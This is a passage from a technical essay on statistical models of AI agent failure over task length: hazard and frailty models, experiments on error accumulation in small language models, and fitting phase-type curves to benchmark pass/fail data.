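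Ord replied that it would be more natural for the agent to face the subtasks one by one, with a different chance of success on each, and wondered what curve this would give. If the chances are independent across subtasks, the average success rate on n subtasks is the average chance raised to the power n, so the hazard is again constant. For differences in difficulty to make the hazard vary, the hard subtasks have to be concentrated in certain tasks. Alternatively, the agent has to perform better or worse than usual throughout a run.

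Nguyen and Fithian provide the strongest evidence that METR's curve reflects difficulty. Their model lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They tested two versions on task families left out of the fit, and both beat the shared-slope logistic on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the fitted curves were nearly the same.

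The gain comes from the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. If an agent with a constant hazard succeeded on 80% of two-minute tasks, it would succeed on only 3.5% of 30-minute tasks. To fit the flat stretch, a survival model would need a hazard that drops almost to zero after two minutes and rises again after 30. Fixed branches with constant rates can't produce this pattern. A chain could if some runs failed almost at once and the rest had to pass through several stages in series. A simpler explanation is that METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard.

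Repeated runs also suggest, like the earlier evidence from GPT-5, that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. If every run were independent, with the success rate that the logistic curve predicts for the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Zhao describes an analysis by Jonas Moss that allows for such differences. It separates success on a typical task of a given length from average success over all tasks of that length, which changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

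METR's horizons may be measuring general ability. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each AI an ability score that doesn't refer to time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the model's own horizons did.

However, difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Holmes and Schmitt cite MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several skills from an earlier benchmark. Models' success rate on these problems was about the product of their success rates on the separate skills, so combining parts lowers success even when a model can usually manage each part. Hilton acknowledges that in his model an agent never fails on anything easier than the hardest subtask, and that an ideal model would give longer tasks both more subtasks and harder ones.

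Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, combines length and difficulty in one formula. He splits a task into n necessary steps and lets πᵢ be the probability of doing step i well enough, given that the earlier steps went well. Then

P(success) = π₁π₂…πₙ = exp(−[−ln π₁ − ln π₂ − … − ln πₙ])

The quantity −ln πᵢ is the surprisal of step i, which is large when success on that step is unlikely. Any success rate can be written this way, so we learn nothing about agents from the formula until we assume how total surprisal grows. Ududec assumes that it grows as a power of n, with some noise, and that its size depends on both the model and the task. Without the noise and the task effects, the success curve is a Weibull curve whose κ is that power. Over a limited range of lengths, a phase-type distribution can approximate a power below 1 with parallel branches and a power above 1 with stages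 in series.

Ududec fitted his formula to METR's data because the logistic model had left patterns in its errors. Certain groups of models tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, and certain groups of tasks were easier or harder than predicted for the same models. His formula removed the first pattern but not the second, and he doesn't know why. One possibility is that some groups of tasks require skills that only some models have, which neither task length nor a single difficulty score can represent.

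### What the middle of the curve can decide

The Weibull and logistic curves in the earlier table differ by at most about two percentage points at task lengths from a quarter of the 50% horizon to twice the horizon. To detect a two-point gap at a quarter of the horizon (that is, to make the gap two standard errors wide), METR would need about 1,900 independent tasks near that length. It has about 230 tasks across all lengths. Repeating the runs would help little, because runs of the same task usually have the same outcome.

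By contrast, the exponential curve is ten points above the Weibull at that length, and about 80 tasks would be enough to detect the difference. METR's data can therefore provide evidence against an exponential success curve without showing whether the Weibull or logistic curve fits better.

It is also unclear whether fixed branches with constant rates are enough to explain the data, since they can produce a logistic curve only if its slope, β, is at most 1. Zhao refitted METR's data and found β above 1 for 15 of 32 models on the older task suite, but for only one of 20 on the newer one. On the older suite, GPT-5 had a β of 1.11, which makes its 80% horizon 0.29 times its 50% horizon, close to the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for these slopes, and a slope that crosses 1 when the tasks change is weak evidence about how agents fail.

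Three parallel branches work as well as either formula if the modeller only needs to predict success near the 50% horizon. The data depart most clearly from all of these curves between 2 and 30 minutes, where the success rate is flat, and adding more branches would not reproduce that flat stretch.

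## Separating change within a task from differences between tasks

A success curve may fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts because agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, as Ord concluded, or because some tasks are harder per minute than others. METR's tasks each have a single length, so its success curves mix the two effects. Zhao worked out how much the curves leave undetermined and what extra data would separate the effects.

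### How much one curve leaves open

Zhao's model gives every task a frailty Z, a multiplier on the hazard that is the same for all runs of that task. A run of a task with length t succeeds with probability

P(success) = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Hard tasks have a large frailty Z. The shape k works like the Weibull κ but describes a single task, so the hazard within the task falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The model assumes that long tasks have the same mix of frailties as short ones.

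The success curve is the average of this probability over Z. With k = 1, it is a mixture of constant hazards, which can match METR's logistic curve exactly if the slope β is at most 1. More generally, Zhao shows that a logistic curve with slope β is compatible with k if and only if k ≥ β. The same holds for a Weibull curve, with κ in place of β.

To see why, substitute u = (t/s)^k. The average success probability becomes E[exp(−Zu)], which must equal 1/(1 + cu^(β/k)) for some constant c. If k equals β, an exponentially distributed Z satisfies this condition. If k is larger than β, a more spread-out Z satisfies it, with some tasks so hard that the mean of Z is infinite. If k is smaller than β, the exponent β/k is above 1, so the curve is flat at u = 0. Since the initial slope of E[exp(−Zu)] is minus the mean of Z, that mean would have to be zero, and no run could ever fail.

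So a Weibull fit with κ = 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. The hazard within each task might be falling, constant or rising steeply. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a κ of 0.53. We can infer the direction of the hazard only from a steep curve. If the model holds, GPT-5's β of 1.11 on METR's older suite would require a rising hazard.

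A chain fitted to a success curve describes a run of a randomly chosen task, and its phases may represent kinds of task instead of conditions that an agent passes through. To describe what happens within a task, the modeller has to give each task its own transition probabilities and needs data that show how much these probabilities vary between tasks.

### Two runs of the same task

Repeated runs provide such data. Suppose an agent attempts a task twice and the two runs are independent, given the task's frailty. Both succeed with probability

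exp(−Z(t/s)^k)² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k)

so two runs both succeed as often as one run of a task with twice the frailty. And because 2(t/s)^k = (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k, this is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The identity holds for every Z, so it holds for the average too:

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Multiplying a length by 2^(1/k) adds 1/k to its base-2 logarithm, so on a graph with log₂ t on the horizontal axis, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k.

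This example uses β = 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour. The last three rows all have the same single-run curve, shown in the first row.

| | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | Length at which the chance is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run succeeds | 75% | 50% | 25% | 60 minutes |
| Both succeed, falling hazard (k = 0.8) | 60% | 33% | 14% | 25 minutes |
| Both succeed, constant hazard (k = 1) | 64% | 36% | 16% | 30 minutes |
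| Both succeed, rising hazard (k = 2) | 70% | 43% | 20% | 42 minutes |

If an agent's 50% horizon is 60 minutes and it has a 50% chance of succeeding twice in a row on 42-minute tasks, the ratio of the two lengths is about 1.43. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 0.5, and k is its reciprocal, about 2.

More agreement between runs of the same task points to a rising hazard. The single-run curve has a fixed amount of spread. If runs nearly always agree, differences between tasks account for most of that spread, and each task must have a fairly sharp length limit of its own, which means a rising hazard.

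For any hazard shape, not just the Weibull, the distance between the two curves measures how much longer a task must be to accumulate twice as much hazard. If the hazard is constant, the task must be exactly twice as long. If the average hazard per minute never grows with length, the task must be at least twice as long, so the curves are at least one unit apart on the log₂ axis. A smaller distance is evidence that the hazard rises somewhere.

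The method accounts for differences between tasks but not for differences between runs of the same task. If an agent misreads a task by chance in half its runs, two fresh runs of that task are still independent. The method therefore attributes the falling hazard to change within the task, even if the hazard is constant in every run. Detecting this would still require copying runs early.

Replacing the Weibull curve with a chain with several phases also requires choosing how the frailty Z acts. In a Weibull model, multiplying the hazard by Z has the same effect as speeding up time, but in a chain the two differ. Speeding up time multiplies every rate, including the rate of repair, whereas multiplying the hazard leaves the mix of phases among surviving runs unchanged. Zhao's identity applies when Z multiplies the hazard.

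### Why end-of-task results can't check the prefix assumption

Even with repeated runs, k describes how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones. It describes how the hazard changes within a task only under the prefix assumption, which for a chain means that the same matrix Q applies to tasks of every length.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. Suppose also that the two-hour tasks are harder from the start, so only 60% of runs on them get through the first hour.

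| | Right after one hour | Right after two hours | Hazard in hour 1 | Hazard in hour 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens in two-hour tasks | 60% | 50% | 40% | 17% |
| What the prefix assumption implies | 80% | 50% | 20% | 38% |

The hazard falls within the two-hour tasks, but the end-of-task results make it appear to rise. This error can't be detected from those results, because 80% followed by 50% is a valid survival curve.

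Zhao proves that this holds in general. If each task's chance of success would fall as the task got longer, we can draw a single survival curve through the end-of-task success rates. A model in which every short task is the beginning of a longer one then fits those rates exactly, whatever happens early in long tasks. No statistical method that uses only end-of-task results can distinguish that model from the true process, however many runs each task gets.

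A higher success rate on longer tasks would, however, contradict the prefix assumption. So would an agent that always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the rest, but solves every 48-step task half the time. Its average success rate is 50% at both lengths. Under the prefix assumption, lengthening a task can't raise its chance of success, so an unchanged average means that no task's chance has changed. But here the chances have changed from 0% or 100% to 50%, and two runs per task are enough to show it. The most likely violation is that longer tasks have harder beginnings, but this only makes the success curve steeper, so neither check would detect it.

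Researchers can separate change within a task from differences between tasks by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. If tasks of different lengths have comparable beginnings, the share of runs still correct at the checkpoint should not depend on task length. The best design gives the agent the same task at two lengths. If length doesn't affect the early steps, the difference in this share between a task's two versions is equally likely to be positive or negative. Researchers can then randomly flip the signs of these differences many times and count how often the average is as large as the observed one.

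### Four experiments with the same steps at two lengths

Zhao built tasks of this kind from arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. All values stay between 0 and 9, and every step has one right answer. The 24-step task is the first half of the 48-step task.

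Each of the four experiments used 100 new tasks and eight runs per task at each length. Zhao fixed the main tests before seeing the results. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version. It did worse in the long version for 65 of the 100 tasks and better for 17.

| Experiment | Model | Steps in the two versions | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps (95% interval) |
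| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

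So the prefix assumption failed every time. With the recommended settings, almost all of the drop on Qwen3-8B came near the end of the shared steps. On steps 19 to 24, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct went wrong when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Longer tasks here have longer lists in the prompt and also ask for more answers. To separate these effects, the third experiment included a version with 48-entry lists that asked for only the first 24 values. The longer lists accounted for a drop of 11.5 points, and asking for more values accounted for 1.3, which is within the noise. An added sentence telling the model to stop at 24 seems to have helped by 3.3 points, which brings the total drop to 9.5. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, but they also led the model to write 42% more, so the cause may be the difficulty of either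 finding the right entry in a longer list or keeping track of longer reasoning.

On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the 31.5-point drop, and asking for more values clearly contributed too, at 11.4 points. Some of those 11.4 points may come from the 69 of 800 long runs that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

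The checkpoints also show how the hazard changes within runs of a single length, without the prefix assumption. If a task's average hazard never grows, its chance of getting through 48 steps is at least the square of its chance of getting through 24. In the pilot, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points below that minimum, so the hazard was greater in the second half for at least some tasks. Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct 24th value. The failure rate per six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the level of an ordinary 24-step task, so the later steps weren't harder in themselves.

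The hazard rose, but by less than end-of-task results suggested. With the recommended settings, a frailty model fitted across task lengths gave a k of 7.45, while the same model fitted to checkpoints within the 48-step runs gave 4.20. The estimate across lengths was also higher in Zhao's other four comparisons.

A chain with fixed transition probabilities does not fit this task. The probability of an error at step 20 depends on whether the task has 24 steps or 48, so no single Q works for both lengths. The hazard also rises within a run. Extra states that record the run's progress could represent this rise, but the modeller would have to estimate their transition probabilities again for every length. Restarting from a checked intermediate value removes both problems, much as the MAKER system does when it gives each move of a puzzle to a fresh agent.

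It is less clear whether this applies to agents. Both models are small, and the task involves no tools and no environment to act in. Zhao's lengths count the values the model must produce, which may not correspond to human minutes. The failure rate for the same steps under the same conditions also differed between experiments, at 1.8% in one and 5.4% in another. Long agent tasks might be harder at the start because they come with more files and longer instructions, but testing this would require real benchmarks.

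### What repeated runs show in METR's data

METR has published the results of individual runs for two versions of its suite, one with 170 tasks and the other with 228. Zhao estimated k from the agreement between runs of the same task, and called a model "frontier" if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes.

No analysis in the main set gave evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao repeated the estimates with different task subsets, weights and ways of pairing runs, and no model's 95% interval for k was entirely below 1 in any of them. Many of the intervals include values below 1, so a falling hazard isn't ruled out, but the repeated runs don't support Ord's inference from the low Weibull κ.

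Many intervals instead suggest a rising hazard (k above 1). This table counts the frontier models whose interval lies entirely above 1.

| Data used | First release | Second release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

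GPT-5's k was about 3.7 in the first release and 2.2 in the second. In an analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. In Zhao's model, that ratio is 4^(1/k), so k would be about 1.6 on average.

The third and fourth rows show a serious weakness. In the second release, the evidence for a rising hazard appears only when Zhao combines tasks that people had completed with tasks whose lengths were guesses. Splitting the tasks widens the intervals because each group is smaller, but the estimates also changed. The median of 1/k over all eligible models, where 1 means a constant hazard, was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, though the last figure covers fewer models. Combining the two kinds of task can distort k in either direction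 if they differ in difficulty and their shares change with length.

Ordinary noise in the task lengths is less of a worry because it makes k look smaller than it is. Dependence between runs would make k look larger. For example, if METR launched several runs together, a server problem could make them all fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches and found no sign of extra agreement within batches. For the frontier models in the first release, however, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out extra agreement large enough to matter.

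An anonymous submission to ICLR 2027, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached a similar result. According to Zhao, it uses the repeated runs to estimate the distribution of frailty without assuming a particular form, and it too finds values of k above 1. It also points out that if difficulty grows as a power of task length, the exponent is added to k.

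For instance, suppose the hazard is constant within each task but proportional to the task's length, so a two-hour task has twice the hazard of a one-hour task. The accumulated hazard is then proportional to the square of the length, so k = 2. A chain with one working state would correctly model each task if its failure probability f increased with the task's length. If the prefix assumption holds instead, k = 2 requires a chain whose hazard rises during the run, such as one with stages in series or several levels of damage.

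The two explanations differ in how many runs should still be on track halfway through a task. If the agent completes a task in half its runs, the share at the midpoint should be 71% with a constant hazard and 84% with a hazard that rises as k = 2 implies. A benchmark with one checkpoint per task could distinguish between the explanations, but METR's data can't because they contain only final results.

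### Errors that lead to more errors

A hazard can rise within a task because a model's mistakes stay in its context and affect what it does next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

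Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But with reasoning switched off, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per turn also fell as runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just old errors carried forward.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Context length affected larger models less. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100,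 but errors in the history still lowered it.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, however, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they didn't refer back to their old answers in their reasoning. Limiting the context to the most recent turns also helped models without reasoning.

If an agent gets worse as its context grows, its transition probabilities change during a run, so a fixed Q is wrong unless the states record how long the run has lasted. A decline caused by earlier errors is compatible with a fixed Q, as long as the states record whether there have been errors. This kind of decline matters for agents that can make an error, repair it and carry on, but it can't affect the survival curve if the first error already counts as failure, because it begins only after that error.

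For example, we can add a state to the clean/contaminated chain (q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05) for runs that have repaired an error but still have it in their context. If such runs make new errors twice as often, with probability 0.06 per step, the mean time to failure drops from 220 steps to 137. The hazard settles at 0.85% per step instead of 0.46%, closing half the remaining gap about every 32 steps. So a chain with fixed probabilities can have a hazard that rises for a long time because errors lead to more errors.

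The size of the effect in agents is hard to measure. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled it, depending on the benchmark, but they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. Comparing runs with and without errors doesn't help much either, because tasks differ in difficulty.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of ordinary runs with no invalid actions, but in only 6.7% of those where invalid actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of its context. The researchers then paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions into the history, leaving the simulated household and the number of remaining actions unchanged. As a control, they inserted neutral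 turns of the same length into other copies of the same runs.

| Turns inserted | Drop in success, failed actions | Drop in success, neutral turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3 to 4.7 points | 0.9 to 2.3 points |
| 2 | 5.7 to 6.0 points | 3.0 to 3.8 points |
| 3 | 8.2 to 8.8 points | 5.6 to 5.9 points |

The failures themselves lowered success by an extra 1.9 to 3.8 points. This effect is real but small next to the 33-point gap in ordinary runs, so much of that gap probably reflects harder tasks. The extra drop didn't clearly grow with the number of failures. A chain for this agent might need only one state for "has failed before", plus some way for success to decline as the context gets longer.

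Part of the effect may be imitation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that had just seen one of their tool calls fail. Repeating the failed call was the most likely next action on many test items, although that call had not been the most likely action on any item before the failure. In a Markov chain, such a model has a low recovery probability r immediately after an error.

Removing errors from an agent's history can make it perform worse if the errors remain in the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the error in the record from the error in the world. In one of their benchmarks, the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, then let another model continue. When they added a note that pointed out the mistake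 and gave the right value, the model got 66% of the next few unfinished entries right, compared with 51% after a neutral note. When they rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

A second benchmark varied whether a database update had happened and whether the agent saw a message reporting success or failure. When the update was missing, a false success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the update was in place, a true success message raised the share from 38% to 49%. "Contaminated" therefore covers at least two conditions with different chances of recovery, one where the agent's history reveals the error and one where the history hides the error. A single r would average over them, and that average would change if the surrounding software began to summarise or clean up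 the history.

Different kinds of error also have different hazards. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time with reasoning off. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and copy a code, or report that the code had appeared before.

| Kind of error | Hazard per step |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong counter | no errors in 8,000 steps |
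| Wrong sum or code | 0.4% to 0.5% throughout |
| Failing to spot a repeat, or reporting a false one | 0.2% in the first 200 steps, 1.1% after that |

Only the last hazard clearly rose. Repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier could occur only late in the run, and false alarms became more common as the model saw more codes. The rise did not come from the model getting worse at the same job, since it missed repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier no more often late in the run than early on. Part of the rise therefore comes from the task and would appear at different points in a task with a different layout. A chain that uses the age of the run in place of these factors would not carry over to other tasks.

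Serval also changed the counter in the model's history to a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. For this error, the recovery probability r is practically zero without the reminder and close to 1 with it, so r depends on both the agent and its surroundings.

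Agents may also get better at handling errors. In the study by Duan and colleagues, agents recovering from a second error of the same type took no more steps than they had the first time in 79.4% of cases. The extra state in the chain can represent this too. If the first repair raises r from 0.25 to 0.40 and leaves the error rate unchanged, the mean time to failure rises from 220 steps to 303. Past errors can therefore raise or lower an agent's hazard. To know which effect is larger, a modeller has to estimate the error and recovery probabilities separately for runs with and without a repaired error.

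## Fitting a phase-type curve and checking it

Estimating a chain's transition probabilities directly requires step-by-step logs, which many benchmarks don't provide. More often, a modeller has only the number of passes and failures at each task length. These counts are enough to fit a curve, but only a simple one.

### The likelihood of a table of passes and failures

Each result shows only whether the time to failure exceeds the task's length. A run that fails a two-hour task may have gone wrong at any point in those two hours, and a run that passes would have failed later, if at all. *Current Status Data* (Jewell and van der Laan, 2002) reviews methods for such data, which are also common in medicine. For example, a single screening shows whether a patient has a disease but not when it began.

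Suppose that nᵢ tasks have length Lᵢ and the agent passes kᵢ of them. A chain with initial distribution α, transition matrix Q and scoring column s gives a task of length L the pass probability

p(L) = αQᴸs

If the results are independent, the number of passes at each length is binomial. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ [kᵢ ln p(Lᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − p(Lᵢ))]

and the best-fitting chain is the one that makes ℓ largest. In continuous time, exp(TL) replaces Qᴸ. The modeller should fix s in advance, from what the grader checks, because a strict grader and an error-prone agent can produce similar pass rates.

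METR's logistic fit is already an analysis of this kind. Jewell (2005), in *Correspondences between Regression Models for Complex Binary Outcomes*, explains that any survival model turns into a regression for yes/no outcomes, with the time of observation as an explanatory variable. For the Weibull curve, the regression is

ln(−ln p(L)) = κ ln L + constant

and fixing κ at 1 gives a constant hazard. Standard regression software can fit this model as well as the logistic one. The method assumes that the time of observation is unrelated to the time of failure, which for benchmark tasks requires the prefix assumption and the same mix of difficulty at every length.

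### What the failure step would add

If a log shows that a run failed at step d, the run contributes ln(αQᵈ⁻¹R) to the log-likelihood. A run that was still working when someone stopped it at step c contributes ln(αQᶜ**1**). If success is also an absorbing state, R has one column for each ending. Qiao, Surya and colleagues (2026) fit the continuous version of this model, including runs that stopped early, in *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data*. A modeller with logs for some tasks and only results for others can add the log-likelihood contributions from both.

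If the hazard is constant, knowing the step at which the agent failed adds little. On a task as long as the agent's half-life, a pass or fail carries 96% as much information about the hazard as the exact failure step would. Pass/fail results are most informative on tasks where the agent succeeds about 20% of the time. But pass/fail results at a single task length can't show whether the hazard rises or falls. Finding that out from passes and fails requires comparing tasks of different lengths, whereas failure steps show it directly.

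*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the run or wait for a larger one. About one run in six ended early, which counted as a failure, and the researchers recorded the step at which it happened. These records showed which models tended to give in at the start. They also showed that the agents' stated reasons shifted from impulse in early failures to weighing costs and benefits in late ones. The final results alone would have shown how many runs ended early, but not when.

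### The expectation–maximization algorithm

If we could see which phase a run was in at every moment, estimating a phase-type distribution would only require counting. The rate of moving from phase i to phase j would be the number of such moves divided by the total time spent in phase i. Asmussen, Nerman and Olsson (1996), in *Fitting Phase-Type Distributions via the EM Algorithm*, replace these unseen counts with their expected values:

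1. Choose the number of phases, the allowed moves, and starting values for α and T.
2. For each run, use the current α and T to compute the expected starts in each phase, time in each phase, moves between phases and exits to failure, given what was observed. This is the expectation step.
3. Set each starting probability to the expected share of runs that start in that phase. Set each rate to the expected number of moves divided by the expected time. This is the maximization step.
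4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

The likelihood can never fall from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum.

Asmussen and colleagues assume that the failure times are known exactly. With passes and failures, only the expectation step changes. Albrecher, Bladt and Yslas (2020), in *Fitting inhomogeneous phase-type distributions to data*, give the formulas for a failure time known only to lie between u and v. For a failed task of length L, the interval runs from 0 to L, and for a passed task it runs from L to infinity. The probability that the run started in phase i is then

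αᵢ [Sᵢ(u) − Sᵢ(v)] / [S(u) − S(v)]

where Sᵢ is the survival function of runs that start in phase i.

The algorithm for a two-branch mixture is short. A share w of tasks has the high failure rate f₁, and the rest have the low rate f₂.

| | Probability that the task is in the high-rate branch | Expected failure time if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed at length L | w exp(−f₁L) / S(L) | L + 1/f₁ |
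| Failed at length L | w(1 − exp(−f₁L)) / (1 − S(L)) | 1/f₁ − L/(exp(f₁L) − 1) |

The new w is the average of these probabilities over all tasks. The new f₁ is the sum of these probabilities divided by the sum of each probability times the task's expected failure time. The update for f₂ is the same, with the other branch's probabilities.

The algorithm can be slow. Asmussen and colleagues used between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds for their examples and found that convergence slows as more information is missing. For a curve with three or four parameters, it is usually quicker to give ℓ to a general-purpose optimiser.

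*PH Fitting Algorithm and Its Application to Reliability Engineering* (Okamura and Dohi, 2016) lists free software for phase-type fitting. Some of it accepts grouped data, meaning counts of failures between successive times. This option is easy to misuse because the results at each length come from different tasks, not from one group of runs followed through every length. If an agent passes 90% of short tasks and 75% of longer ones, it would be wrong to enter 15% of runs as failing between the two lengths. The correct input is one interval per result.

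### Restricted forms and starting values

A free chain has far more parameters than its survival curve can determine, so the matrix the algorithm returns depends on its starting values. Asmussen and colleagues fitted free and Coxian chains to the lengths of four kinds of telephone call. For three of them, the two chains gave indistinguishable curves but very different matrices. In most of their experiments, a Coxian chain fitted almost as well as a free one with the same number of phases. The main exception was a chain with a 15-phase loop that produced waves.

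Restricted forms are safer for pass/fail data because they have fewer ways to produce the same curve. They are also easy to impose, since any starting probability or rate that begins at zero stays at zero. Three forms cover most needs:

- A two-branch mixture has three parameters and a falling hazard.
- A Coxian chain with p phases has 2p − 1 parameters and allows the hazard to rise or fall.
- A clean/contaminated/failed chain has three probabilities, but if all runs start clean, the survival curve determines only two combinations of them. The modeller has to take one, such as the recovery probability r, from logs.

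The likelihood can have several local maxima, even for restricted forms. Asmussen and colleagues fitted a three-phase Coxian chain to the same set of telephone calls from two starting points and got two different curves. A modeller should try at least a few dozen starting points, spread the initial rates over the range of task lengths, and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

### A worked fit

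Suppose an agent attempts 140 unrelated tasks once each, 20 at each of seven lengths. The best-fitting exponential has a failure rate of 0.50 per hour, which is a half-life of 83 minutes. In the best-fitting two-branch mixture, 48% of tasks have a failure rate of 1.98 per hour and 52% have a rate of 0.216 per hour. The last column shows how much higher the mixture's log-likelihood is than the exponential's at each length.

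| Task length | Passes out of 20 | Pass rate | Exponential | Mixture | Mixture's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 minutes | 18 | 90% | 94% | 88% | 0.19 |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 75% | 88% | 79% | 1.25 |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 65% | 78% | 65% | 0.85 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% | 61% | 49% | 0.45 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 35% | 37% | 35% | 0.01 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% | 13% | 22% | 0.31 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 10% | 2% | 9% | 1.85 |

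The log-likelihoods are −79.07 for the exponential and −74.17 for the mixture, a gain of 4.9. Some gain is guaranteed because the mixture has two more parameters. Information criteria penalise extra parameters, and lower values are better. The Akaike criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and it is lower for the mixture, at 154.3 against 160.1. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) multiplies the number of parameters by ln 140 ≈ 4.9 instead of 2, and the models are practically tied, at 163.2 for the mixture and 163.1 for the exponential.

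The usual likelihood-ratio test is unreliable here because a mixture with two equal rates is an exponential whatever the value of w. A better test is to simulate many tables from the fitted exponential, fit both curves to each, and count how often the gain is at least 4.9.

Okamura and Dohi call choosing the number of phases an unresolved problem and recommend AIC or BIC for it. The parameter count should be that of the curve (at most 2p − 1), not the number of entries in the matrix. For pass/fail data, no curve can fit better than one that passes exactly through the observed pass rates, which has a log-likelihood of −74.02 here. A third branch could therefore raise the log-likelihood by at most 0.15, so there is no reason to add one. If the observed rates rose anywhere, the limit would be the log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve that never rises. *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation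 and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010) studies smooth versions of that curve, which can also be used to estimate the hazard without choosing a chain.

Tasks in the middle of the length range do little to distinguish the exponential from other curves. If we refit the exponential to only the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, its half-life becomes 65 minutes, and no curve can improve on its log-likelihood by more than 0.55. Even if all 140 tasks were in this range, with the same pass rates, the limit would be only 1.3. Under AIC, two extra parameters are justified only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.

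The choice between the mixture and the exponential depends heavily on a few results for the shortest and longest tasks. If the two eight-hour passes had been failures, the mixture's gain would drop from 4.9 to about 1.8, and AIC would slightly favour the exponential. If every run starts clean, the hazard of the clean/contaminated/failed chain rises towards its limit, so those passes can't favour the chain over the exponential, which is its best fit to this table.

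The fitted branches are also much less certain than the fitted curve. The mixture's success rate at one hour is 49%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. But the share of tasks in the high-rate branch has a standard error of 27 points, and that branch's failure rate is 1.98 per hour, with a standard error of about 1.5. *EM Estimation in Phase Type Models* (1995), a doctoral thesis, therefore computes standard errors for quantities that the data can determine, such as the height of the curve at a given time.

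### Repeated runs and task families

If the agent attempted each of the 140 tasks eight times and always got the same result as before, the extra runs would add no evidence about the shape of the curve. Treating all 1,120 runs as independent would still raise the mixture's gain from 4.9 to 39.

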